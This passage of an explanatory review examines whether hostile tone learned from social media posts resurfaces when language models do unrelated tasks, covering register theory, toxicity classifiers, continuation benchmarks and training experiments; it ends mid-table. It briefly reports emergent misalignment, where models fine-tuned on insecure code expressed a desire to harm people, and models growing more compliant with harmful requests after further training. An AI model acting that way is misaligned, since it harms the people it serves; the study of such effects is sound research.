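# Does a hostile register learned from social media resurface in unrelated tasks?

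## What register is, and what would count as its resurfacing

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting the next word across very large collections of text. These include books, news articles and computer code, but also web forums and social networks, where people often address one another with open contempt. A model that predicts such exchanges well has to be able to produce an insulting reply, because that is often what comes next. This doesn't mean the model will insult someone who asks it for a work email or the date of a treaty. Whether the hostile tone carries over to unrelated requests is an empirical question, and answering it requires separating several things that people usually group together as "tone".

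### Register, style, content and persona

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad use "register" to mean a variety of language that goes with a particular situation. They describe any register in three parts: the situation, the words and structures common in it, and the function that connects the two. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are dealing with each other directly. A news report has few of these because its author addresses nobody in particular. The situation is more basic than the language, since people use conversational forms because they are in a conversation.

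A hostile register, as the term is used here, is wording that insults, mocks or shows contempt for the reader or a third party, whatever facts it conveys. It is mostly a matter of what linguists call tenor, which *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (Argamon, 2019) explains as the relationship between speaker and audience, including their social roles. A register can be as broad as social media posts or as narrow as replies in a political quarrel on one forum. Registers differ in how often features occur, and seldom in whether they occur at all; even news reports contain pronouns. So one rude sentence does not put a text in a hostile register, and showing that a model has acquired one requires comparing the rate of hostile wording over many answers with a baseline.

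*Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Yang and Carpuat, 2025) summarizes how linguists distinguish style, the language habits of a person, a group or a period, from register, which varies with the situation. The paper also cites an argument that blurs this distinction by claiming that individual authors differ because they write in slightly different registers. It notes that computer scientists use "style" loosely enough to include formality, which is closer to register, and positive or negative sentiment, which is arguably content. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) distinguishes dialect, which depends on the social background of the people who produce the language, from register, which depends on the social context.

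Content is the facts, claims and advice in a text. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, point out that a text can be correct in content and still seem unnatural because its wording does not fit the register. For example, a code reviewer could write "This function fails on an empty list" or "Even a first-year student would have noticed that this function fails on an empty list." A programmer could fix the bug from either comment, because both make the same technical claim. The second also criticises the reader, so content and register are never completely separate.

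Of these terms, persona is the hardest to distinguish from register. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the set of characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across documents from one speaker. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona and two registers, and predicting what that person will write requires knowing both the persona and the situation. A model trained on ten thousand insulting posts could therefore learn that people write this way in forum quarrels, in which case the insults should appear only in other quarrels. Or it could learn that the speaker it is writing as is a contemptuous person, in which case contempt may well show up in an email too.

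### How training sets a model's tone

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model only predicts how documents continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) observes that predicting the continuation of a forum discussion requires simulating its participants, including their goals, writing styles and personality traits. The base model that pretraining produces has no fixed register and matches the tone of the text it is given, whether courteous or abusive.

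Developers then post-train the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, adjusting it towards replies that people find helpful and accurate. This pulls the model towards one way of speaking. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts and compared each continuation with what the human author had written next. In English, most models shifted away from involved, conversational prose and towards informational prose. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a companion work by the same team, reports that base models generally kept to the original register better than models trained to follow instructions. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) also found less varied grammar and vocabulary in instruction-trained models, but it compared newer tuned models with older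 base models, so post-training may not account for the whole difference.

A model trained to be polite probably keeps the capacity for a hostile register. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the internal activity of three models as they played hundreds of characters. Calm and methodical traits lay towards the Assistant's end of the main axis, and flippant and bitter ones towards the other. They concluded that post-training moves a model to the Assistant's region but holds it there only loosely. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that post-training changes how a trait is expressed without erasing the internal direction that pretraining formed.

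Researchers studying hostile text train a finished model on it in one of two ways. Continued pretraining means more next-word prediction on raw text, such as whole threads. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with model answers. The choice could matter a lot, because a raw thread has many speakers, none of them the Assistant, whereas a fine-tuning example presents the insult as the Assistant's own answer. Marks and colleagues propose that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. If they are right, hostility should spread further from insults in fine-tuning examples than from the same insults in raw threads. They are unsure how complete their account is. Later fine-tuning can also erode the behaviour that post-training instilled, as Minder and colleagues note, and a model that has lost some of its trained politeness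 may turn curt whatever the new text was like.

### Measuring hostility

Researchers can't read a hundred thousand model answers, so they use software to rate most of them. For years the standard tool was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive other people out of the conversation. Google's *When computers learn to swear* explains that the software scores a comment by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Studies commonly count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5, the cut-off that *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) applied to sentence openings from the web, though some use 0.7.

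The number is easy to over-read. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool. They stress that a score does not correspond to severity, or to the share of readers who would object. Several of the faults they list bear directly on register:

- The tool scores text without context, so a sentence gets the same score in a forum quarrel as in a letter from a bank. That discards the situation, which is what defines a register in the first place.
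- It scores only the first 501 characters. An insult at the end of a long code review would not count.
- It over-flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs, which confuses dialect with hostility.
- Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When researchers rescored one benchmark with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%.

Contempt is also broader than swearing. Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers label about 44,000 comments, with separate labels for hostile, insulting, dismissive, condescending, sarcastic and unfairly generalising remarks. A classifier that relies on surface cues will probably detect the insults but miss much of the condescension, which is the more likely form of hostility in an answer about tax law.

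Perspective API goes out of service on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The main alternative is to use a second language model as a judge. The researcher writes instructions and a set of labels, and the judge assigns one label to each answer. Lu and colleagues, for instance, had a judge model sort answers into full, partial or no role-playing. The researcher can show the judge the prompt as well as the answer and ask about contempt in particular. But whoever writes the instructions decides what hostility means. Hartmann and colleagues advise anyone who uses a judge for toxicity to publish its settings and system prompt, and they prefer human labels where feasible.

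### Four explanations for one rude answer

When a model gives a rude answer, the simplest explanation is that it copied the register of its prompt, such as an angry message or half a rant that the user pasted in. Nieth and colleagues distinguish between asking a model to continue a text, which already shows the patterns of the register, and describing a situation from which the model must work out the register. They argue that continuation mainly tests pretraining. A hostile continuation of a hostile opening is therefore weak evidence of how the model writes elsewhere.

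The model may also have been following the prompt. If the prompt requests a typical reply from a notoriously unpleasant forum, an unpleasant reply is correct and shows only that the model knows the register.

The question of resurfacing is about leakage, in which a model answers a neutral prompt with contempt even though the task has its own register. The facts and advice in the answer are still sound.

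Finally, the rudeness may be one symptom of a change in the model's whole character. The best-known version is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples becomes broadly harmful. Marks and colleagues describe models that learned to write insecure code and then expressed a desire to harm people. Such a model might be rude, but it might equally give dangerous advice in polite, professional language. Researchers therefore cannot use a toxicity score to distinguish leakage from a change of character. To do that, they have to grade the content of the answers separately from their wording.

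### One model, four tasks

Suppose a research team trains a polite assistant model on insulting replies from a forum, then gives it a new forum thread, a customer's email, a piece of code to review and a maths problem.

The new thread is nearly the same as the training task, so an insulting reply shows only that the model learned the register. This test is still worth running because a civil reply would suggest that the model had not learned it, and civil answers on the other three tasks would then mean very little.

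A customer emails to ask, in neutral language, why a parcel is late. The model is again replying to one person's message, as in the forum text it was trained on, though the expected register is quite different. Contempt in the reply would be near transfer, meaning that a learned tone appears in a task resembling the training text. That would be bad for a company using the model, but only weak evidence for a theory of how tone spreads. The evidence would be weaker still if the customer's email were abusive, because the model could be copying the email's tone.

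Code review is closer to a forum quarrel in tenor than in topic, because one person judges another's work, and some human reviewers do so harshly. A model might have learned to write scathing reviews in pretraining, and the new training might only have loosened the restraint on them. If the model writes a sneering code review but a courteous email, a reasonable guess is that the hostility is tied to situations where someone has made a mistake.

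The maths problem offers almost nothing to be hostile about, since it contains no opponent, error or dispute. An insult here ("the answer is 42, as anybody who finished school could see") would be far transfer, a learned tone appearing in a task that does not resemble the training text. The answer is easy to check, which helps show what the training changed. If the answer is right but the wording is contemptuous, the training has changed the model's register without changing the content. If the answer is also wrong, the training may have damaged the model's ability, or changed its character so that it no longer tries to help, and it would take further questions to tell which.

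Courtesy on unrelated tasks would not fully rule out a change in the model's persona. Minder and colleagues use a definition under which a persona need not behave identically everywhere. For example, a contemptuous person can write a polite email when the job requires it, and the contempt may show only in what the email recommends.

### The standard of proof

A convincing demonstration of leakage needs a neutral prompt, a task far from the training text, and a comparison model trained on civil text from the same platform. A neutral prompt ensures that the model is neither copying a hostile tone nor following an instruction to use one. Both the user's message and any hidden instructions must be neutral, since a system prompt to be "blunt" or "edgy" is already a request for part of the result. A distant task rules out the possibility that the hostility appears only because the test resembles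 the training text.

Researchers are most likely to skip the comparison model, and skipping it does the most damage. Comparing the hostile-trained model only with the original shows the effect of everything that came with the extra training, including informal spelling, short replies, the forum's favourite topics and any general loss of politeness. A comparison model trained on encyclopedia articles would not isolate hostility either. *Corpus Similarity Measures Remain Robust Across Diverse Languages* (2022) treats social media, web pages and Wikipedia as three distinct registers, so a gap between a forum-trained and an encyclopedia-trained model could come from forum language in general. Training the comparison model on civil posts from the same forum, matched for topic, length and quantity, leaves hostility as the main difference. The match is still imperfect because people tend to be rude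 in order to say particular things, so the two sets of posts will differ somewhat in content.

Minder and colleagues, who studied values instead of rudeness, used a strict form of this matching. They gave all their models the same post-training. For the model that was not supposed to learn from harmful documents, they kept those documents in the training batches but turned off learning on them, so its batches were identical to the ordinary model's.

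The comparison also needs to account for chance variation. When Nieth and colleagues measure how far a model's writing is from human writing, they first measure the distance between two random samples of human writing, and treat only a larger distance as meaningful. A similar test here would train the civil comparison model more than once, measure how much the rate of contemptuous answers varies between runs, and check whether the hostile-trained model's rate falls clearly outside that range.

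## Benchmarks of toxic text continuation

Much of the early evidence on hostile machine-written text comes from tests in which researchers give a model the opening of a sentence, let the model finish it, and score the result with a classifier. Finishing a sentence from the web is almost the same task as pretraining, so these tests fall well short of the standard of proof described above. They did lead to one of the few experiments in which a team trained the same model on toxic text and on civil text from a single source and compared the results.

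### The test and its first results

In 2020 Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts from the OpenWebText Corpus, a public collection of about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored sentences with Perspective API and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, because a random sample would have contained very little toxic text. They cut each of the 100,000 sentences in half and used the first half as the prompt. Prompts average about twelve tokens (the words and word fragments that models process and generate).

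Each model continued every prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scored the continuations. The team reported two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Both measures reflect a model's most toxic continuation of each prompt rather than its typical one.

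On non-toxic prompts (those with a toxicity score below 0.5), OpenAI's GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. The toxicity probability was 0.50 for GPT-3, a far larger model, and 0.60 for GPT-1, which was trained on books instead of web pages. In a sample of sentences from those books, 9.1% scored as toxic, so a model can learn hostile wording without social media. On toxic prompts, all the models had a toxicity probability between 0.82 and 0.90.

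The most direct evidence on register comes from a model called CTRL, whose developers marked every training text with a code for its source. A user can supply a code to request that kind of text. On non-toxic prompts, CTRL's toxicity probability was 0.50 with the code for web links and 0.44 with the code for Wikipedia. The Wikipedia figure surprised Gehman and colleagues, who describe this version as trained on Wikipedia alone, but both settings use the same model, which was also trained on web pages and books. When the Wikipedia code was the only input, the model's expected maximum toxicity was clearly lower than that of the others tested. Adding half a sentence of web text removed most of this difference. This is roughly what one would expect if a model infers register from its context and gives the immediate wording more weight than a label.

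The non-toxic prompts are also less neutral than their name suggests. Half of the 100,000 full sentences scored at least 0.5 for toxicity, but only 21,744 of the prompts did, so at least a third of the 77,272 non-toxic prompts are the opening halves of toxic sentences. Some, such as "So, I'm starting to think she's full", lead almost inevitably to an obscenity. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which every model they had not modified produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9. The innocent-looking ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase. A model that continues such a prompt rudely is accurately predicting the rest of the sentence.

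### From 25 attempts to one

A toxicity probability of 0.48 sounds as if GPT-2 were abusive half the time. To estimate the rate for a single continuation, suppose that every prompt carries the same chance *p* of a toxic result. The chance that all 25 continuations are clean is then (1 − *p*)^25, so

0.48 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^25, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.52^(1/25) ≈ 0.026.

That is 2.6%, or about one continuation in 39, if every prompt is equally likely to produce toxic text. Because prompts differ, the average rate is at least 2.6%. The published figure counts a prompt once whether it produces toxic text in one of 25 continuations or in twenty. At the extreme, 48% of prompts would produce toxic text every time and the rest never, and the average rate would be 48%.

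A direct measurement suggests that the true rate is near the low end. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, generated one continuation per prompt with GPT-2 small and found that 4.2% exceeded the threshold. They used only part of the prompt set and a later version of Perspective, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

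### Training GPT-2 on toxic and on civil pages

Gehman and colleagues also tested whether training text changes the tone of a model's output. They ranked the OpenWebText pages by toxicity score and took about 150,000 from the top 2% and as many from the bottom 2%. The toxic pages had an average score of 0.59 and the civil ones 0.02. The team continued GPT-2's pretraining on each set separately, for three passes, after excluding any page that had supplied a prompt. They then repeated the test, and also had each model write with no prompt at all. The toxicity probabilities over 25 samples were:

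| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| After training on toxic pages | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| After training on civil pages | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The effect is large. Toxicity rose after training on toxic pages but fell after the same amount of training on civil pages, so extra training alone can't explain the rise.

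If the rate is the same for every prompt, 0.48 and 0.77 correspond to 2.6% and 5.7% per continuation, so toxic training roughly doubled the rate on non-toxic prompts. This assumption is safer without a prompt, because every sample starts from the same point. The unprompted rate rose about sixfold, from 1.6% to 10.1%. A non-toxic prompt therefore prevented much of the increase, apparently because the model had learned that pages are usually toxic but still treated a civil opening as evidence that a page was not.

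A side measurement of perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, supports this reading. On civil web pages, the original GPT-2 had a perplexity of 20.25, the toxic-trained model 20.78 and the civil-trained model 20.79. After three passes over toxic pages, the toxic-trained model could therefore predict civil writing as well as the model trained only on civil pages. It seems to have kept almost all its knowledge of the civil register, while the kind of text it produced by default changed.

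The experiment does well on one requirement for showing leakage, because it includes a comparison model trained on civil text from the same source. Much of the later work lacks such a model. The two sets of text are only roughly matched, though, because pages from opposite ends of a toxicity scale will differ in subject as well as tone.

The experiment is much weaker as a test of transfer to unrelated tasks, because the prompts came from the same corpus as the training pages and the task was the one the model had just practised. It did not include tasks such as writing an email or a proof. GPT-2 also had no post-training, so it had no polite Assistant for the toxic pages to corrupt. The higher rate of toxic web text after training on toxic web text shows that continued pretraining can shift a model's default register quite easily. It does not show whether the shift would persist in a task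 with a firm register of its own.

### Where the toxic text came from

To trace the source of GPT-2's toxicity, the team scored OpenWebText and the corpus OpenAI had used to train the model. In OpenAI's corpus, 4.3% of documents had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, compared with 2.1% in OpenWebText. The difference is odd because OpenAI had excluded pages from a list of offensive Reddit forums.

Gehman and colleagues matched web addresses to Reddit's records and found that at least 212,000 OpenWebText pages, or 3%, had been shared on subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted access to). At least 63,000 of these pages are also in GPT-2's training data. That data includes at least 40,000 pages shared on r/The_Donald, a quarantined subreddit, and 4,000 shared on r/WhiteRights, a banned one. Pages from banned or quarantined subreddits scored as toxic more often than pages from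 other subreddits. Less reliable news sites also tended to have a higher share of toxic pages (the rank correlation between reliability and toxicity was −0.35).

Both corpora consist of pages that Reddit users linked to, not the users' own comments, and nearly all the most common sites in OpenWebText are news outlets. The corpora show what hostile communities read and shared, but probably contain much less of how their members spoke to one another. They are therefore not enough to conclude that GPT-2 learned to talk like the members of these forums, and RealToxicityPrompts is only indirect evidence about models that learn from forum quarrels.

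### Harmless training can also raise toxicity

Companies release models that have already had post-training, and other developers often fine-tune them further. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) examined the effects of doing this with harmless data. They took six small open models from Google, Meta and Microsoft and fine-tuned the chat versions on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers. They made a single pass through the data, using a method that saves compute by adjusting only a small part of the model.

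The team then gave each model 2,400 prompts. A thousand were a random sample from RealToxicityPrompts, another thousand were among its most severely toxic, and 400 concerned race, gender, age or religion. Each model wrote one continuation of up to 50 tokens, always choosing the most probable next word. A hate-speech classifier scored the results, so these percentages are not comparable with Perspective's. The shares of toxic outputs were:

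| Model | Before post-training | Developer's chat version | Chat version after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxicity rose in five of the six models, although the Dolly data contain no intentional abuse. The statistical analysis found no credible change for Llama-2. Most of the increase came from the severe prompts. Gemma-2B rose from 1.5% to 14.6% on these prompts and from 0.5% to 3.7% on the random sample. Phi-3.5 hardly changed on the random sample (1.2% to 1.4%). The models mainly became less resistant to continuing text that was already hostile, which was described earlier as copying the prompt.

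Hawkins and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The models may have forgotten their safety training, and if so, they should drift back towards their rates before post-training. Or they may have picked up the patterns of the new data, and if so, models trained on the same data should end up with similar rates. The results partly fit both explanations. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1 returned almost exactly to their original rates, but Gemma-2B overshot and Llama-2 did not return at all. The spread between the six models also narrowed, from 0.6–6.3% before training on Dolly to 5.8–8.8% after it. But the original rates were fairly close together too, so one pass over one dataset can't show which explanation is right.

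The team also tested fine-tuned versions published by other developers. An "uncensored" Llama-2 reached 10.0%. A Gemma-2-2B whose developer had tried to remove its refusals reached only 0.8%, compared with 0.6% for the ordinary chat version. At least in that model, refusing requests and avoiding abusive language seem to be separate behaviors.

Gemma-2B's toxicity rose eightfold after training on polite instructions, so a similar rise after training on insults would prove little without the civil comparison model described earlier.

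### Scores for newer models

Newer scores are not directly comparable with those from 2020, because Jigsaw has retrained Perspective since then. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) found that the original models' continuations on RealToxicityPrompts, the rescored benchmark mentioned earlier, also received lower scores. In a public ranking of 37 models, one of OpenAI's older models rose from 35th place to 23rd when its unchanged output was rescored. A recent model's low score may partly result from the retrained classifier giving lower scores.

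Comparisons within a single study avoid this problem. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) tested seven open models on toxic and non-toxic prompts. On non-toxic prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's toxicity figure fell from 20.33% before instruction training to 2.58% after it, and Mistral 7B's fell from 21.67% to 4.67%. On toxic prompts, the trained versions still reached 62.79% and 79.26% respectively, compared with about 99% for the originals. The paper defines these figures as average toxicity scores, which can't be right, since several of them exceed the maximum scores in the same table. They are best read as a ranking within the study. Even so, there is a clear pattern in which instruction training nearly stops a model from turning an innocent opening into abuse but does much less to stop it from continuing abuse.

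Training a model to reason can undo part of this. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared ordinary chat models of up to 14 billion parameters with versions that developers had trained to work through problems step by step. They used 1,200 toxic prompts and a neutral system prompt. Average toxicity was:

- 17.72% for the chat models
- 20.28% for models that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning
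- 31.37% for models that had learned by reinforcement, where correct answers earn a reward
- 41.93% for models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning

In the last group, a system prompt that prohibited toxic content lowered the figure only to 40.89%. None of this training aimed at hostility, and much of it concerned mathematics and code. The last group also refused 83% of harmless ethics questions that the chat models had almost always answered, which is a sign of general damage. Kini and colleagues found that models that had drifted further from the original tended to do worse across their tests, though they present this as a diagnosis and not as proof of a cause. Toxicity alone did not follow that order. On the toxicity prompts, the model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning had drifted slightly further than the one trained by reinforcement, yet its type of training raised toxicity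 far less. The findings extend those of Hawkins and colleagues to newer methods and share a limitation with them, because toxic prompts mostly measure copying.

Comparable figures for the leading commercial models are hard to find. Kini and colleagues list toxicity as not evaluated in the reports on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both now have successors. Hawkins and colleagues, however, note that the technical papers for Gemma, Phi-3 and Llama 2 reported toxicity rates. The benchmark's most detailed results therefore concern small open models, and may be a poor guide to how the assistants most people use would behave.

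### What the classifiers mistake for hostility

Some of the text behind these scores is not hostile. GPT-2 continued a sentence about how male mussels spit with a garbled description of their reproduction, which Perspective scored at 0.74. CTRL, in its Wikipedia setting, wrote a deadpan anatomical description that scored 0.80. Perspective gives high scores to sexual vocabulary whatever the attitude behind it, so even encyclopedic text can count as toxic.

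Swearing has a similar effect. A friend's obscene compliment can contain the same words as an insult, and *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) cites earlier criticism that Perspective relies on such words and so raises many false alarms. Still, swear words don't account for all of the measured toxicity. When Gehman and colleagues blocked GPT-2 from using a long list of profanities and slurs, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.43.

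Mentions of minorities also raise toxicity scores. Hartmann and colleagues describe Jigsaw's own early tests, in which the sentence "I am a gay man" counted as toxic. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 tended to repeat identity words from its prompt, more so for minorities than for majorities. A model could therefore get a higher toxicity score in a continuation test just by staying on the subject.

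To measure the bias against African American English, they used an automatic detector to estimate how likely each text was to be in that dialect. Toxicity scores rose with that likelihood, with a correlation of 0.16 for the prompts and 0.21 for the human-written continuations. These correlations are weak, but they also appeared in text the models wrote without a prompt.

Polite contempt produces the opposite error. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's agreement with human judgements of incivility never exceeded 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. That kind of incivility is closer to a hostile register than most of what RealToxicityPrompts captures.

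Errors that affect every model in a comparison should partly cancel out. They cancel less in the training experiment, because Perspective both selected the toxic pages and scored the models trained on them. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of sexual content or African American English, then the toxic pages contained too much of it, the model learned to write more of it, and Perspective rated the model's writing as more toxic as a result. Classifier bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 0.09 against 0.93, but how much of the gap reflects contempt is unknown. Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own reading of 100 GPT-2 texts and found a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.83 for web pages.

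A more recent test of Perspective was much less favourable. Atil and colleagues had students label posts and machine-written sentences from earlier research on hate speech and offensive language, then tested several classifiers on 982 of them. Perspective's accuracy was 0.50, lower than the 0.53 it would have scored by calling every text harmless. With the cut-off set at 0.20, which had performed best on a separate sample, Perspective flagged roughly three quarters of the harmless texts. Part of the failure arose because the team defined toxicity differently from Perspective, focusing on hate speech, abuse and sexual harassment. Language models given only instructions did considerably better, with accuracies between 0.73 and 0.77, although the student labellers agreed with one another only moderately.

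## Experiments that train models on social media posts

The continuation tests gave models more of the kind of text they had just been trained on. To find out whether a tone carries over to other tasks, researchers have to train a model on posts and then test it on something else, and few have done so. Three recent experiments are relevant to this question. One team trained models on tweets and tested them with science questions, harmful requests and a personality questionnaire. Another trained a model on replies from political forums and then told it to calm down abusive users. A third used synthetic documents that describe people as exploitative in the even tone of a policy report, which helps to show whether a model can pick up a hostile attitude without hostile wording.

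None of the three experiments meets the full standard of proof described earlier, and each one's gaps limit what its results can show about leakage.

### Popular tweets and a personality questionnaire

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether trivial online content harms language models as some people fear it harms human readers. They selected tweets in two ways from a public collection of a million, most from 2021 to 2023.

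One selection classified tweets by length and engagement, regardless of meaning. A junk tweet had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, while a control tweet had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. For the other selection, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled each tweet as junk or high-quality. Under its instructions, junk included conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam and boastful lifestyle posts. Three researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their labels matched the model's 76% of the time.

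Neither selection used hostility as a criterion. Xing and colleagues cite research suggesting that ranking posts by engagement can amplify hostile emotions, so the popular tweets may well be ruder than the ignored ones. But a short, popular tweet can also be a joke or a football score.

The team trained versions of four chat models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Each version received continued pretraining, with three passes over 1.22 million tokens of tweets, and then brief instruction tuning on 5,000 ordinary requests with answers. The original models received the same instruction tuning, so the tweets are the main difference between them and the tweet-trained versions. The junk and control sets had the same number of tokens but different numbers of tweets. When tweets were selected by popularity, the junk set must have held over 40,000 tweets and the control set fewer than 12,200,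 so the junk-trained models also saw many more abrupt changes of speaker and subject.

For personality, Xing and colleagues used TRAIT, a multiple-choice test that produces a score from 0 to 100 for each trait. They also had a judge model rate answers to harmful instructions from a set called AdvBench, where a higher score means a riskier answer. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Measure | Original | Long, ignored tweets | Short, popular tweets | High-quality tweets | Low-quality tweets |
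|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 | 24.2 | 20.9 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.1 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 70.6 | 82.0 |
| Risk on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

Training on junk tweets raised the model's psychopathy score from 2.2 to 75.7. But training on the control tweets, which were long and had no likes or shares, raised it by 37.5 points, slightly more than half as much. The junk tweets therefore account for only the other 36 points. For narcissism, comparing the junk-trained model with the original understates the effect of the junk tweets. The junk-trained model scored 13.5 points above the original but 25.1 points above the control, because the control tweets had lowered the score.

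The harmless control tweets most likely made the model look more psychopathic because further training undid some of its original post-training. Hawkins and colleagues saw this when training on polite instructions made models more toxic. The control tweets also raised the risk score on harmful requests, which is consistent with this. Some of the change could also have come from the model getting worse at choosing between answers. That would move its score towards that of random guessing, which on a multiple-choice test is far above 2.2. Guessing is a much less convincing explanation for the score of 75.7. Training on the same amount of raw text from an encyclopedia would help show how much of the control effect comes from Twitter in particular.

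Xing and colleagues also mixed junk and control tweets in different proportions. In the popularity selection, narcissism rose and agreeableness fell fairly steadily as the share of junk increased. Psychopathy changed less steadily, with scores of 39.7, 39.3, 29.4, 74.1 and 75.7 at 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% junk. In the quality selection, the model trained on 80% junk scored 9.3 on psychopathy, compared with 25.8 for the model trained on none. These swings suggest that a small change in the training data can move the score by ten points or more, so the smaller gaps in the table may not mean much.

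The trait changes also do not form a consistently hostile character. Low-quality tweets raised psychopathy by 20.3 points over the control, but they also raised agreeableness by 11.4 points and slightly lowered narcissism and Machiavellianism. The popular tweets produced a more coherent pattern, tending to raise all three dark traits and lower agreeableness across the four models, although four models are few for an estimate of this kind.

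TRAIT places the model in concrete situations and records which action it chooses. Xing and colleagues cite this design, along with the test developers' finding that the results are robust to changes in the prompt, in reply to the objection that a model's account of its own personality means little. The reply is fair, but it doesn't make the test a measure of register, because the model only chooses an answer from a list. A model could explain a callous choice courteously, or insult the person asking while choosing the kind action. The scores are therefore evidence about what the model would do or advise, but not about how it would word an email.

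One habit related to length did carry over from tweets to a distant task. Xing and colleagues gave the models school science questions and told them to think step by step. The original Llama answered 77.2% correctly, the model trained on long, ignored tweets 72.1%, and the model trained on short, popular ones 57.2%. They then had GPT-4o-mini sort the failures. The most common fault was giving no reasoning at all, which appeared in 84% of failures for the model trained on short, popular tweets and in more than 70% for every version. They attribute this partly to the short, fragmentary posts in the training data.

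If that is right, the model carried a feature of the Twitter register into science questions, even though the prompt called for something else. This is the closest the experiment comes to far transfer of a way of writing. But brevity can't be the whole explanation. Training on junk tweets selected by length alone lowered science accuracy by 10 points compared with the control, while selecting them by popularity alone lowered it by 16.6 points, so something else about popular tweets also did harm.

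In the same comparison, training on short tweets raised the risk score on harmful requests by 28.6 points over the control, while training on popular tweets raised it by only 6.4. This hints that hostility was not what weakened the model's safety training, because if angry viral posts were responsible, popularity should have mattered more than length.

The damage was also hard to undo. Xing and colleagues increased the later instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000. The larger set contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk tweets. The best repaired models still fell 17.3 points short of the original on the science questions and 17.4 points short on harmful requests. The effects of training on raw posts can therefore persist after extensive instruction tuning, at least in a small model, though this may not hold for the personality scores.

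### Reddit replies and the job of a moderator

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges an abusive message and is meant to restore civil conversation. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) studied whether a language model writes better counterspeech when it has more information about the forum and the person it is answering. One idea was to make the model sound like a regular member of the forum.

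The researchers fine-tuned a chat version of Meta's LLaMA2-13B on about 7,500 pairs of comments and replies (an appendix gives the number as about 5,000) from five political forums on Reddit, including r/politics, r/progressive and r/The_Donald. Unlike the tweets in the Brain Rot experiment, the Reddit replies were used as the model's own answers during training. Marks and colleagues would expect this arrangement to have the stronger effect.

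Cima and colleagues tested each version on 128 toxic comments from the same five forums. They told the model in the prompt that it was a moderator and should answer the comment "in a respectful manner". Each version wrote one reply per comment, and the researchers classed a reply as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5. They also counted replies with no sign of moderation, meaning replies that neither gave the user a direction nor appealed to a norm such as respect.

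Some versions had trained on other material as well. One dataset contains 500 pairs of hateful messages and prepared counter-arguments, and another contains 2,974 replies that people wrote to intervene in hateful Reddit threads. The results included:

| Version of the model | Toxic replies | No sign of moderation |
|---|---|---|
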